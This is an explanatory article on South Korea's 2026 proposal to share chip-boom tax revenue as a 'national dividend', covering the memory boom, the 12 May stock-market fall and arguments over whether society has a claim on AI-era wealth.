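# Whether AI companies owe society a dividend: the debate over South Korea's 2026 proposal

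## What did South Korea's policy chief propose?

The national dividend (*gungmin baedanggeum*, also translated as "people's dividend" or "citizen dividend") is a proposal to return part of South Korea's gains from the artificial intelligence (AI) boom to all its citizens. Kim Yong-beom, then policy chief to President Lee Jae-myung, put it forward in a long Facebook essay in May 2026. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the country's two big memory-chip makers, were earning record profits from chips for AI data centres. Kim expected the boom to bring the state much more tax than its budget had assumed, and he wanted the country to agree on principles for using that money before spending it. Many people instead understood him to mean that the companies should hand over some of their profit.

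The post mattered because Kim was then chief presidential secretary for policy, a senior aide in the presidential office (the Blue House, or Cheong Wa Dae). According to Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom's "AI National Dividend" the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?*, investors and politicians had repeatedly read his Facebook posts as government policy. The presidential office called this one a personal opinion. Kim has since left the job. *또 김용범 국민배당금?* (2026), a 30 November report in the Korean business daily 이데일리, refers to him as the former policy chief.

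Accounts differ by a day on when he posted the essay. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026), the fullest English account of the essay, dates the post to 12 May. The same newspaper's report on that day's trading puts it on the night of 11 May, Korean time, and its *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal* and Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) also give the 11th. So the essay went up late on Monday 11 May, and the press covered it on Tuesday, when share prices in Seoul fell sharply.

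### Why AI needs so much memory

Kim's essay, "A Country at a Different Level", starts with memory chips, a classic boom-and-bust industry. Makers build factories when prices are high, and prices collapse when the new supply arrives. Kim argued that the present boom differs from earlier upswings because AI is a new kind of industrial infrastructure and Korea is at the centre of it. Demand first came from data centres that train AI models. It has since spread to inference (running the trained models for users), AI agents, "sovereign AI" that countries run for themselves, and robots. Kim wrote that each of these uses needs more memory than the one before and adds to the earlier demand instead of replacing it.

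The engineering gives him some support. The Korea Development Institute's *반도체산업, 위기에서 슈퍼사이클로* (2026), the July issue of its economics monthly, includes an explanation of why AI needs so much memory by Lee Seung-woo, head of research at the brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities. In older computers the processor was fast and memory was slow, so engineers used as little memory as possible and buyers treated it as a cost to cut. Large language models changed this. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and the machines that run it have to keep them in memory. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, even before the model starts processing a request.

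As the model reads and writes text, it also saves intermediate results for every word fragment in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows as conversations get longer and as more people use the system at once. Agents add to it because several may work on one long task, and each has to store or copy the context.

Memory needs to be fast as well as large. To generate text, the processor has to fetch parameters from memory repeatedly, and if they arrive slowly, the expensive processor sits idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the delay because manufacturers stack its chips and connect them so that far more data can move at once.

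HBM has also made ordinary memory scarce, because both need the same production capacity. In September, *삼성·SK하이닉스, 3분기 190조 육박...또 사상 최대* (권, 2026) reported a KB Securities estimate that HBM would take up 33% of Samsung's capacity for DRAM (the standard working memory of computers) in 2026, up from 27% the year before, and 40% in 2027. Buyers of high-capacity server memory were waiting up to 52 weeks for delivery, compared with the normal six. Prices have risen with the shortage. *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026) reports from Samsung's quarterly filing that the company's average memory price in January to September was about 270% above the 2025 average, or nearly four times as high.

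Profits have grown to match. The Samsung figures below come from 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다[종합]*. SK Hynix's figures for the first two quarters come from 권 (2026), in *삼성 107조 이어 SK하이닉스도 '역대 최대'…3분기 영업익 77조 전망*, and its third-quarter figure comes from Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

| Operating profit in 2026, trillion won | Samsung Electronics | SK Hynix | Together |
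|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 57.2 | 37.6 | 94.8 |
| April–June | 89.5 | 60.5 | 150.0 |
| July–September | 107.4 | 83.3 | 190.7 |

The combined figure has doubled since Kim wrote, when only the first quarter was over. According to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026), nearly all of Samsung's third-quarter profit, 106.5 trillion won, came from its chip division, while the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances lost money. SK Hynix's operating profit for the quarter was $62.8 billion, or 80% of its sales. Nvidia, the American company whose AI processors use much of this memory, made about $63.7 billion in its most recent quarter.

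Semiconductors accounted for 24.4% of South Korea's exports in 2025, or $173.4 billion out of $709.7 billion, according to KDI. This figure covers all chips from all makers and mostly predates the surge in memory prices, so the 2026 share is probably higher.

Kim said the boom is structural, and there is evidence that it will last. SK Hynix told investors that it expects the shortage to last through 2030, and it has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. But SK Hynix sells memory, so it has reasons to predict scarcity. The agreements also let prices move with the market within a range set by both sides, as 박 (2026) explains in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*. Competitors are growing too. CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of DRAM, expected third-quarter revenue about seven times that of a year earlier. Lee leans towards Kim's view but accepts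 that the industry cannot escape its cycles, because investment increases supply, which makes prices unstable.

South Korea's past corporate tax receipts are a reason for caution. They rose from 55.5 trillion won in 2020 to 103.6 trillion in 2022, fell to 62.5 trillion in 2024 and recovered to 84.6 trillion in 2025. The results since May fit Kim's claim that this boom is much larger than the last one, but they do not show whether it is permanent, because a very large cyclical upswing would look the same at this point.

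### From scarce chips to a national dividend

Assuming demand will last, Kim argued that Korea could change from a country whose exports rise and fall in cycles into a "technology monopoly economy" that earns excess profit from scarcity year after year. Excess profit is profit above the return that investors need to make an investment worthwhile. Economists use a related term, economic rent, for income from owning something scarce beyond what is needed to keep it in use.

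"Monopoly" only loosely describes an industry in which Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of the United States compete. Samsung has 38.3% of the DRAM market by value. Kim had in mind a combination of conditions: high technical barriers, very few producers, governments that treat the supply chain as a matter of national security, and customers who must keep upgrading. He added that Korea makes memory, batteries, displays, power equipment and industrial automation within one supply chain. He said the United States leads in design and platforms but has a limited manufacturing base, while China has the factories but lacks other countries' trust.

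Kim wrote that excess profits in the AI era concentrate by their nature and will go mainly to people who already have access to productive assets: shareholders in the memory companies, key engineers, and owners of property and other assets in and around Seoul. He expected much of the middle class to feel the boom only indirectly, through a stronger won that makes imports cheaper, limited government transfers, and perhaps a modest rise in the value of what they own. Later results illustrate his point about shareholders. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026, and Samsung's cash dividend for the third quarter alone came to 30 trillion won. His claim that little will reach everyone else is a prediction, and the outcome depends partly on what the government does.

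Kim then argued that the fruits of the AI infrastructure era do not belong to particular companies alone, because they grew out of an industrial base that the entire population built over half a century. He wrote that part of them should therefore go back to all citizens "structurally", which suggests a standing arrangement rather than a one-off gift. He provisionally named this the national dividend.

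The essay also makes a more practical argument, that a government expecting a great deal of unplanned money should decide in advance what it is for. This argument does not depend on who built the chip industry. During the semiconductor boom of 2021 and 2022, the state collected more tax than it had planned for and, according to Kim, spent the money without setting any principles beforehand. The current boom could be far larger. In an earlier post, Kim predicted historic tax revenue for 2026 and 2027 if the boom lasted until 2027. He cited Norway, which put its oil revenue into a state investment fund, as a country that had planned ahead.

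Kim left open how the dividend would be used, saying the principle mattered more than any single programme. He listed assets to help young people start businesses, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, support for artists, stronger pensions for the elderly, and education accounts for the transition to AI. He also included paying down the national debt and building up a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) as options. None of these is a universal basic income, which is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. Most would go to particular groups, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to return something to "all citizens". The dividend was part of a wider plan in which Kim also called for second chances for failed entrepreneurs, more public support for culture, and immigration of both engineers and care workers.

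He attached a condition, saying, "If there is no excess tax revenue, the national dividend is a hollow idea". Other translators render "hollow idea" as "pipe dream" or "fantasy". There is excess revenue for 2026, at least, which 김 and 이 (2026) put at 63 trillion won in early December in *'깜짝' 초과세수 63조 국민에 나눠줄까…전문가 "빚부터 갚아야*.

### Where 100 won of profit goes

That condition determines what kind of proposal this was. Seeing why requires separating four sums of money that news reports conflated. The numbers in the following example, including the tax rate, are invented.

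Suppose a chip maker has 100 won of taxable profit. This is *company profit*, the money left from sales after costs. If investors would have built the factory for a return of 30 won, the remaining 70 won is *excess profit*. The company's accounts don't show that figure, so someone has to estimate it, and economists may well disagree about it.

Ordinary *corporate tax* doesn't depend on the difference. At a rate of 25%, the company pays 25 won on its full profit of 100 won and keeps 75 to invest, pay out to shareholders or share with staff. But the government drew up its budget months earlier, when it expected the company to make only 60 won and pay 15 won in tax. The extra 10 won is *excess tax revenue*, meaning tax collected beyond the budget forecast. Kim's proposal was about how to use those 10 won.

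A windfall tax, an additional tax on unusually high profits, works differently. The table sets it beside the national dividend, in won:

| | Tax the company pays | What the company keeps | What citizens receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 25 | 75 | No earmarked share |
| National dividend using half of the excess tax revenue | 25 | 75 | 5 |
| 20% windfall tax on excess profit, all of it for citizens | 39 | 61 | 14 |

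The company's position is the same in the first two rows. The state has 25 won in both, and the rows differ only in what it does with 10 of them. In the third row, the state takes a further 14 won from the company, which would require the National Assembly to pass a new tax. Kim's essay, as written, did not propose one, but in the KDI issue the management scholar Jeong Heung-jun suggests that Korea consider a special tax on excess profit above a set standard.

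In practice, excess tax revenue does not all come from Samsung and SK Hynix. The government budgeted 390.2 trillion won of national tax for 2026 and raised the forecast by 25.2 trillion in March, citing rising asset markets as well as the chip boom. Excess tax revenue also differs from a budget surplus. The tax researcher Oh Jong-hyeon explains in the KDI issue that excess tax revenue is tax collected above the planned amount, while a surplus is money left over after spending, so a year can have plenty of one and little of the other.

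The definition also creates a difficulty for Kim, because excess tax revenue depends as much on the forecaster's error as on the size of the boom. If the budget in the example had been based on a correct forecast of 100 won of profit, the company would still have paid 25 won in tax, but excess tax revenue would have been zero. Kim's case for a dividend rests on high profits that last. If they do last, the finance ministry will learn to expect them, and the excess will shrink even as the tax keeps coming in. A permanent national dividend would need a different measure, such as receipts above a long-run average.

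Samsung and SK Hynix are AI infrastructure companies, and the profits at issue come from making the chips that AI runs on, not from building AI models. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are on the buying side, since they need the computing power these chips provide and someone has to pay for it. Alphabet, which owns Google and builds its own models, is one of Samsung's five largest customers. Kim's proposal asked nothing of AI developers, and a Korean budget rule would not settle whether they owe the public something.

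Much of the coverage lost these distinctions. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) says Kim proposed returning part of the companies' excess profits, then in the next sentence explains the idea as redistributing excess tax revenue. Park's cartoon caption in *I have a dream* describes a system for sharing the record profits of Samsung and SK Hynix with all Koreans. Former prime minister Chung Un-chan, who heads an institute for "shared growth", complained in *The truth about profit-sharing (KOR)* that some media had dragged profit-sharing into a debate about tax revenue, and that critics had then attacked profit-sharing itself as communist-style redistribution.

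Kim is partly to blame for this. He asked how society could institutionalise "structural excess profits", and he ended by hoping that Korea would be the first nation to return the excess profits of the AI era to improve people's lives. Someone who read only those lines could reasonably think he wanted the profits themselves. His half-century argument supports that reading too. If the whole population helped to create the gains, it is hard to see why its claim should stop at tax that the companies already owe, and Kim never said that a claim on the rest would be wrong. But he referred to record excess tax revenue both in the passage on how to use the money and in the condition he attached. On 12 May, with the market already falling, he said that he had meant excess tax revenue and was not proposing a new windfall tax.

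## Did the proposal make the stock market fall?

Share prices in Seoul fell steeply on 12 May 2026, the first trading day after Kim's essay, and many news reports blamed the essay. The essay probably contributed to a burst of selling that began at around 10 a.m., mainly because English-language reports made it sound like a claim on company profits. It explains much less of the loss that remained at the close.

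### 12 May by the hour

The KOSPI is the main index of South Korean share prices, and Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make up a large part of it. The index levels below come from Asia Business Daily, Financial News' *KOSPI Holds in the 7,900 Range Ahead of 8,000* (2026) and Lim's *KOSPI Falls to as Low as 7,421, Trades Around 7,630* (2026).

| Korean time | KOSPI | Against the previous close |
|---|---|---|
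| Close on 11 May, before the essay | 7,822.24 | |
| 9:00 a.m. on 12 May, opening | 7,953.41 | +1.68% |
| Early trading, high of the day | 7,999.67 | +2.27% |
| 9:55 a.m. | 7,922.08 | +1.28% |
| Between 10 a.m. and 1:30 p.m., low of the day | 7,421.71 | −5.12% |
| 1:30 p.m. | 7,632.12 | −2.43% |
| 3:30 p.m., close | 7,643.15 | −2.29% |

Kim had posted the essay the night before, but Samsung and SK Hynix still reached record prices in early trading, and the index came within a point of 8,000. Heavy selling started at around 10 a.m. The index fell 7.2% from its high to its low, and nearly all of its rebound had happened by 1:30 p.m.

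The news reports are harder to fit into this sequence than the prices. razomua.media's *Facebook Post Crashed South Korean Kospi by 5%* says that word of the post began to spread at around 10 a.m., which would match the turn in prices, but gives no evidence for the time. The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Plunges... Foreign Media Cite Yongbum Kim's AI National Dividend Proposal* says the index plunged "immediately after" Kim posted, which cannot be right if he posted the essay the previous night. Korean outlets were still publishing accounts of the essay late in the session, including one from Financial News at 3:20 p.m., ten minutes before the close.

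Bloomberg, whose reports did the most to spread the claim that the proposal caused the fall, covered the essay while the market was open. The updated version, Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026), says the essay "fueled sharp swings" and the KOSPI recovered part of its loss after Kim clarified that he meant excess tax revenue. By this account, the clarification came after the low and before at least part of the rebound, but the article doesn't give the exact time.

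The presidential office later called the post a personal opinion unrelated to any internal discussion or review. AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* credits this statement with the partial recovery in chip shares, but razomua.media reports that the office made it after trading had closed. If that timing is right, the statement can't have caused the recovery.

A claim that the market lost more than $300 billion in value also circulated. It appears in gmt8press, which gets Kim's name wrong and says the plunge came half an hour after the opening, before the market had turned. No major news agency appears to have confirmed the number, so the percentage falls are more reliable.

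### "AI profits" or tax on AI profits

The Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Protests Bloomberg's "Distorted Reporting on AI National Dividend"* gives Bloomberg's first headline as "South Korea Proposes National Dividend Using AI Profits". A trader who saw only that headline could reasonably expect the state to take money from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Kang's *Bloomberg Says Kospi Whipsawed by ‘AI Citizen Dividend’ Remarks*, Bloomberg reported that some investors read the post as a sign of additional tax on chip makers. By 1:16 a.m. on 13 May, Korean time, Bloomberg's opening sentence referred to "taxes on AI profits", which is closer to what Kim wrote, though a reader could still take it to mean a new tax.

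Other outlets, like Bloomberg, described the proposal as profit sharing. AsiaNews used "AI profit sharing" in its headline, though the article referred to excess tax revenue. Semafor wrote that citizens should "share in the profits" of the chip boom.

President Lee responded on X on 13 May that Kim had been talking about excess tax revenue, and he called reports of a plan to distribute companies' excess profits fake news. English versions of the post differ on whether the government was reviewing a plan to distribute the excess tax revenue. In The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), Lee says it "is reviewing" such a plan, which would contradict his office's statement of the day before. In The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Praises Bloomberg's Correction on 'National Dividend'*, he describes Kim's idea as a proposal to consider distributing the revenue. The second version fits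 better with the office's denial on 14 May that it had ordered a review of how to use the extra chip revenue, reported in Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae Says Report on Using Semiconductor Windfall Tax Revenue* (2026).

The same day, the office wrote to Bloomberg demanding a correction and an apology. It objected to the claim that Kim had clarified his position belatedly, since in its view he had meant tax revenue all along. Bloomberg later corrected its account of where the money would come from. On 21 May Lee praised the correction and attacked Korean outlets that had not made one.

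The office's letter also blamed Bloomberg's framing for confusing the market and hurting investor sentiment. This too is a causal claim, but about the coverage rather than the essay. According to Financial News' *Ruling Party Says, "It Makes No Sense That Semiconductor Dividends Would Send* (2026), the ruling Democratic Party's spokesperson called it "utterly absurd" to say that Kim's remarks had caused the plunge, while the opposition's floor leader, Song Eon-seok, said that the market had "reacted immediately" to an anti-market view. However, a night and an hour of trading near record highs passed before the market fell.

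### The case for a link, and the case against

Homin Lee, a strategist at Lombard Odier in Singapore quoted by razomua.media, argued that the speed of the fall showed that Kim's comment had triggered it. His argument has some merit. Worries about interest rates and the Middle East had been around for days and don't obviously explain why buyers disappeared at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. The market also rebounded after Kim clarified that he wasn't proposing a windfall tax, as we would expect if fear of one had caused the fall.

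But the speed of the fall does not show what caused it. Once prices start to drop in a market that has risen 86% since January, other investors rush to secure their gains, and their selling can push prices down further. Korean shares were also volatile in 2026. Financial News' *Broken KOSPI hits 32nd sidecar and 6th circuit breaker* (2026) reported the 32nd "sidecar", a five-minute halt to computer-driven program trading after a sharp move in share futures, by 7 July. The rebound has another possible explanation. Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan quoted in Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index closes at 7,643.15* (2026), attributed it to bargain hunters who thought the drop had gone too far.

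Asia Business Daily made the best-known argument against a link, based on the timing. It pointed out that the essay was already public when the market opened higher and the two chip makers set records, and that the index lost ground again in the afternoon, after the clarification. It concluded that the causal relationship was uncertain. This is a good argument that the essay itself was not the trigger, but it is weaker against the news coverage. Foreign investors did much of the selling, and few of them are likely to read long Facebook posts in Korean, so they may have learned of the proposal only from the first English headline.

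But foreign investors had begun selling before the essay appeared. *KOSPI Ends Lower After Briefly Hitting 7,999* (Seo, 2026) reports that they had been selling heavily since 7 May, and that analysts thought part of the selling was mechanical. A fund that may hold only a certain proportion of its money in Samsung has to sell when a rising share price pushes its holding past that limit. Seo also reports stalled talks between the United States and Iran and a surge in American and Japanese long-term bond yields. Investors were also waiting for American inflation figures.

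The pattern of losses across companies fits poorly with the windfall-tax explanation. If investors feared a levy on chip profits, chip makers should have fallen more than other companies. The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Closes Down Over 2% at 7,640* (2026) reports that Samsung closed down 2.28% and SK Hynix 2.39%, almost exactly as much as the index, while brokerages fell 6.25%, construction companies 5% and the battery maker LG Energy Solution 5.34%. Overall, 733 shares fell and 146 rose. At 1:30 p.m., SK Hynix was down only 0.69%.

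SK Hynix's share price gives some support to the view that the proposal caused the fall. The stock had risen so much in early trading that it closed 6.7% below its high of the day, at 1,835,000 won according to DigitalToday. The index closed 4.5% below its own high. But Samsung, which had even larger profits to tax, closed 4.3% below its high, a slightly smaller drop than the index's.

Chip shares abroad do little to explain the fall. American chip shares had been strong before Seoul opened, which is one reason the KOSPI started so high. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, then fell 3.01% in the next New York session, according to Bloomingbit's *Kospi Falls Below 7,500 Early on May 13 After US Inflation Shock*. That session began hours after Seoul had closed, so it can explain why Korean chip shares dropped again on the morning of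 13 May, but not the fall at 10 a.m. the day before.

The index was back above its pre-essay level within two days. Figures in Financial News' *KOSPI Falls on Foreign Selling, Hovers in the 7,710 Range* (2026) imply a close of about 7,981 on 14 May. The next morning the index passed 8,000 for the first time, reached about 8,040, and fell back into the 7,600s by early afternoon. The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Falls to 7,600 During Session on Foreign Selling* (2026) attributes that reversal to foreign selling. This drop came three days after the first and was similar in size and starting level, which suggests that the first could have happened even if Kim's essay had little effect.

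### How an event study would separate the effect

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They work out how the share would normally have moved over the same minutes and subtract that from what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with a benchmark, and α is the share's usual return when the benchmark does not change, which is close to zero over a few minutes. The researcher estimates both from earlier trading days.

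The KOSPI would be a poor benchmark, because Samsung and SK Hynix make up so much of it that subtracting the index would remove part of the effect. Foreign memory makers are a better one, because they share the chip cycle with the Korean companies but would not pay a Korean tax on chip profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SK Hynix normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in a group of foreign memory shares. In the half hour after a headline, the group falls 1% and SK Hynix falls 5%. The expected fall was 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3.8%. That figure has to be compared with abnormal returns in ordinary half hours, because a fall that would stand out in a calm year might not in 2026.

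The study would repeat this for the first Korean story, the first English headline and Kim's clarification. If fear of a windfall tax drove the fall, the abnormal return should be strongly negative after the English headline and positive after the clarification. If selling began before any headline appeared, that explanation fails. The window for the presidential office's statement would be the opening on 13 May, because the market was closed when the statement came out.

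Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, could serve as the benchmark because it trades in Tokyo during Seoul's hours. Micron's home market in New York was closed, since 10 a.m. in Seoul is 9 p.m. there. Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, trades in Taipei, where the exchange opens at 10 a.m. Korean time, so it offers no comparison for the hour before the turn. A second comparison, with Korean companies outside the chip industry, would account for anything that affected the whole country, such as foreigners selling Korean shares generally. The closing figures provide a crude version of this second comparison, and they show no extra loss for chip makers.

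### The same idea in November

On 30 November Kim Min-seok, leader of the ruling party, suggested using excess tax revenue for a national dividend or "K-Bonus" while household incomes and domestic demand were weak. 박 (2026), in *김민석 "내수 부진에 초과세수 활용한 '국민배당·K-보너스' 검토할 때*, reported his Facebook post at 11:14 a.m., during trading hours. If investors dislike the idea itself, they could have reacted that day by selling shares.

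Stock prices rose. The KOSPI was already up 3.18% at 9:30 a.m. (윤, 2026, *'5000피' 탈환 코스피⋯증안펀드 기대에 장 초반 3% 상승*). An hour after the report of Kim Min-seok's post, the exchange had to pause program buying because share futures were climbing so fast, and the index closed 6.21% higher (Jun, 2026, *Seoul stocks surge more than 6% on foreign buying, stabilization fund hopes*). The two chip makers rose more than the market.

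| | 12 May | 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the idea | President's policy chief | Ruling party leader |
| Source of the money in early reports | "AI profits" in English headlines | Excess tax revenue |
| KOSPI at the close | −2.29% | +6.21% |
| Samsung Electronics | −2.28% | +7.04% |
| SK Hynix | −2.39% | +11.44% |
| Foreign investors, net | Sold 5.6 trillion won | Bought 2.9 trillion won |

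*KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (Lee, 2026) reports that the index kept rising and closed at about 5,518 on 3 December, its sixth daily gain in a row. The party was still pressing for the proposal on 6 December, according to *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026).

The rise in share prices that morning doesn't show that investors welcomed the dividend, because they had a much bigger reason to buy. A week earlier, a worldwide sell-off in AI shares had taken the KOSPI to its lowest close since January. Financial firms were now starting to pay 10.76 trillion won into a fund meant to support share prices, and regulators had agreed to enlarge it. The analysts quoted in *'증안펀드 기대' 코스피 6% 급등⋯'5200선' 회복* (윤, 2026) discuss the fund, cheap AI shares and foreign buying, but none mentions the dividend. The buying could easily have hidden a small negative effect of the proposal.

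Still, a proposal to hand out excess tax revenue caused no visible alarm when the source of the money was clear from the start. This fits equally well with the view that investors in May were reacting to a possible tax on profits and the view that they weren't reacting to Kim at all.

### What one day's prices can show

A share price reflects the after-tax earnings investors expect from a company and how risky they think it is. The national dividend would not change those earnings, so if shares fell in response to Kim's essay, investors either misread it or read it correctly and expected a new tax to follow. Kim's wording gave investors some reason to expect one.

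Even if the proposal's effect on share prices could be measured exactly, it would not show how likely investors thought such a tax was. A 2% drop could reflect a 10% chance of losing 20% of a company's value or a 40% chance of losing 5%. Forced selling and nervousness can also deepen a fall, even when investors' earnings forecasts haven't changed.

A lower share price also doesn't mean that companies will build less. In the earlier example, a windfall tax of 14 won makes the shares worth less, but investors still get more than the 30 won they needed to build the factory. If investors expected a tax to leave them with less than 30 won, companies could build less, and the effect would show up in factory plans over several years.

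## Does society have a claim because it helped create AI wealth?

Kim defended the national dividend partly by arguing that the whole population had built the industrial base behind the chip boom. This is a version of the contribution argument, that those who profit owe a share to everyone who helped create the wealth. The argument gives the public a good claim to payment for things that companies have paid little to use or have taken without permission. It is a much weaker case for equal payments to every citizen, and it applies better to AI developers than to Samsung and SK Hynix, whose tax Kim wanted to distribute.

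Enrique Dans, who teaches innovation at IE University in Spain, argues that AI has "an accounting problem" (Dans, 2026). In *Centros de datos, contenidos y electricidad*, a column of 8 July for the Spanish newspaper El Español, he writes that data centres use electricity, water, land, grid capacity, tax breaks and fast-tracked permits, while other people bear much of the cost. Once built, they employ few people and import much of their technology, so the regions that compete for them get little back. Dans makes the same argument about training data. He says AI companies absorbed knowledge that universities, the media, free-software communities, authors and researchers had accumulated, then enclosed it in proprietary models. He describes the share that companies hint they might return to society, something like 5%, as a tip meant to legitimise plunder.

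The column doesn't mention South Korea, and it is aimed at AI developers and data centre owners, not memory makers. It fits a view Dans had developed over several months. In *No, esos no son los “arquitectos” de la inteligencia artificial*, Dans (2025) objected when Time magazine made the "architects of AI" its people of the year, because he thought the choice repeated the industry's story about a few visionary leaders. In April, in *¿Cae mal la inteligencia artificial?*, Dans (2026) wrote that if machines do more of the work, the important question is how to redistribute the benefits. He found OpenAI's idea of a public wealth fund reasonable in theory, but was uneasy that it came from a company whose power was growing faster than democratic control over it.

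The remedy Dans proposed in July would make companies pay all the costs they generate, including grid connections, water, energy, emissions and the use of content. A company that did so could keep the rest of its profit, however large. His complaint that 5% isn't proportional to the value the companies appropriated goes further, because it sounds like a claim on the profit itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supplying a data centre with power costs the public 10 won, and the owner pays 8 won and makes a profit of 100 won. The owner would owe 2 won if it only had to cover its costs, but it might owe 20 or 50 won if society had a claim on the profit. Dans gives no method for choosing that amount. A large dividend from company profits would require a claim of this second kind.

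### Paine, Douglas and Simon

The claim on profit is more than two centuries old. In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, the English-born revolutionary Thomas Paine held that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. Farmers made it far more productive and deserved to own that improvement, he argued, but nobody could separate the improvement from the land, so landowners ended up with both. Paine concluded that they owed the community a "ground-rent". He wanted a national fund to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, financed by a tenth of all property that changed hands at death, and more where there were no direct heirs.

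A chip factory's profit isn't much like land, and whether it contains something similar, an economic rent, is a separate dispute. Paine's second argument is closer to Kim's. He wrote that personal property is "the effect of society", since someone alone on an island, or even a continent, could never become rich. He argued that whatever people accumulate beyond what they make with their own hands comes from living among others, and that they owe part of it back.

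But Paine also wrote that dividing acquired property equally would be just only if everyone had contributed in the same proportion, "which can never be the case". His plan nevertheless took the same tenth from both land and acquired property and paid it out in equal sums. Equal payments make sense as compensation for an equal birthright in the earth, but it is still hard to justify them by contribution, because people contribute unequally to a merchant's fortune.

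C. H. Douglas, a British engineer, proposed a "national dividend" about a century before Kim used the phrase. According to Morgan, Douglas had his original insights while working at an aircraft factory in Farnborough during the First World War. He thought economists who traced wealth to land, labour and capital had left out the most important sources. He names two of them in a passage quoted in The People's Credit's *A Summary of Heydorns Social Credit Economics*. One is the cultural inheritance, meaning the knowledge, tools and methods that earlier generations left. The other is the "unearned increment of association", the extra output people get from working together, as when ten people move a log that none could move alone. In this view, every citizen is an heir to both. The Distributist Review's *Social Credit* explains that citizens would have a beneficial share in the country's machines,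 meaning a right to the income without direct ownership.

Douglas (1924) gave another reason, unrelated to inheritance, in *Social Credit*. He argued that about a quarter of the available workers, working seven hours a day, could already produce more than the world could consume. If people could claim goods only by working, many would have no claim. He favoured a system that aimed simply to deliver the goods, without concern for "abstractions such as justice". Consumption has grown so much since 1924 that his estimate looks badly wrong, but people who expect AI to replace most workers now reason in much the same way. Their case for a dividend depends on whether the jobs disappear and doesn't require anyone to owe anything for the past.

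Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who helped found AI research, estimated the size of the inheritance in "UBI and the Flat Tax", a 2000 essay for Boston Review. He compared incomes in rich and poor countries and reasoned that differences in effort could not explain so large a gap. He attributed the rest to social capital, by which he meant mainly shared knowledge and the ability to organise, and put its share at about 90% of income in countries like the United States. He wrote that one could defend a flat income tax of 90% on moral grounds, but he suggested 70%, with roughly half of the proceeds going to existing government programmes and the rest to equal payments of about $8,000 a year per person.

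Simon's comparison shows convincingly that where people live matters more to their income than how hard they work, but it doesn't establish who owns the 90% he attributes to society. Nearly all income would disappear without society, but it would also disappear if everyone stopped working, so the same method could assign almost all income to either society or workers.

### What the public put in

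To get from this history to a dividend, the contribution argument needs four premises:

1. AI wealth could not have arisen without public inputs.
2. The companies did not pay the full value of those inputs.
3. Anyone who supplies an unpaid input has a claim to a share of the gains.
4. The right way to settle that claim is a dividend to everyone.

South Korean society did help create the wealth of the country's chip makers. Breeze in Flow's *Korea Is Selling the Bottleneck of the AI Economy* observes that the country spent decades building capacity that is now part of the AI supply chain. In 1986 the state's electronics research institute brought Samsung, Goldstar (now LG) and Hyundai together to develop a new generation of DRAM, and the government paid for much of the work. Hyundai's chip business later became Hynix, now SK Hynix, and nearly collapsed in 2001. Creditors, including state-owned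 banks, saved it by making new loans and exchanging debt for shares. The United States treated the rescue as a government subsidy and put duties on the company's chips, though Seoul denied directing the banks.

The state is still putting public money into AI. President Lee told parliament on 2 November that it would invest 21.3 trillion won in AI and three large projects covering fields such as semiconductors and physical AI (robots and other machines that act in the world). This is nearly twice the current year's amount, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment in record budget* (2026). It is about a ninth of what Samsung and SK Hynix earned together in the third quarter. Six weeks after his essay, Kim said that the AI era needed new state infrastructure, IANS's *S. Korea calls for aggressive investment in AI infrastructure* (2026) reports.

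AI developers depend on a different mix of support. The Oxford Internet Institute lists tax breaks, direct funding, privileged access to public land, water and electricity, and looser rules on data, labour and the environment. Developers also needed an enormous amount of human writing, which the American senator Bernie Sanders makes the centre of his case. In *La IA es un recurso público. Deberías tener la mitad*, a Spanish version of his article published by Sur, he says AI is built on "our collective intelligence", from books and songs to computer code and conversations.

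Critics can fairly ask why AI companies should owe society anything special, since a barber needs roads, schools and courts too. One answer is that they owe nothing special, because everyone who profits owes something back, and Samsung owes more than the barber only because it has profited more. Simon would have agreed, since his tax applied to all income. But that argument supports a general tax on profits, which South Korea already has, rather than a dividend from AI in particular. To justify singling out AI, the dividend's defenders have to identify something AI companies received that the barber did not. For developers, this is everyone's writing, which they used to train their models. For SK Hynix, it might be the company's rescue in 2001. The argument is harder to make for Samsung, because the state also gave shipbuilders, steelmakers and car makers the kind of support Samsung received.

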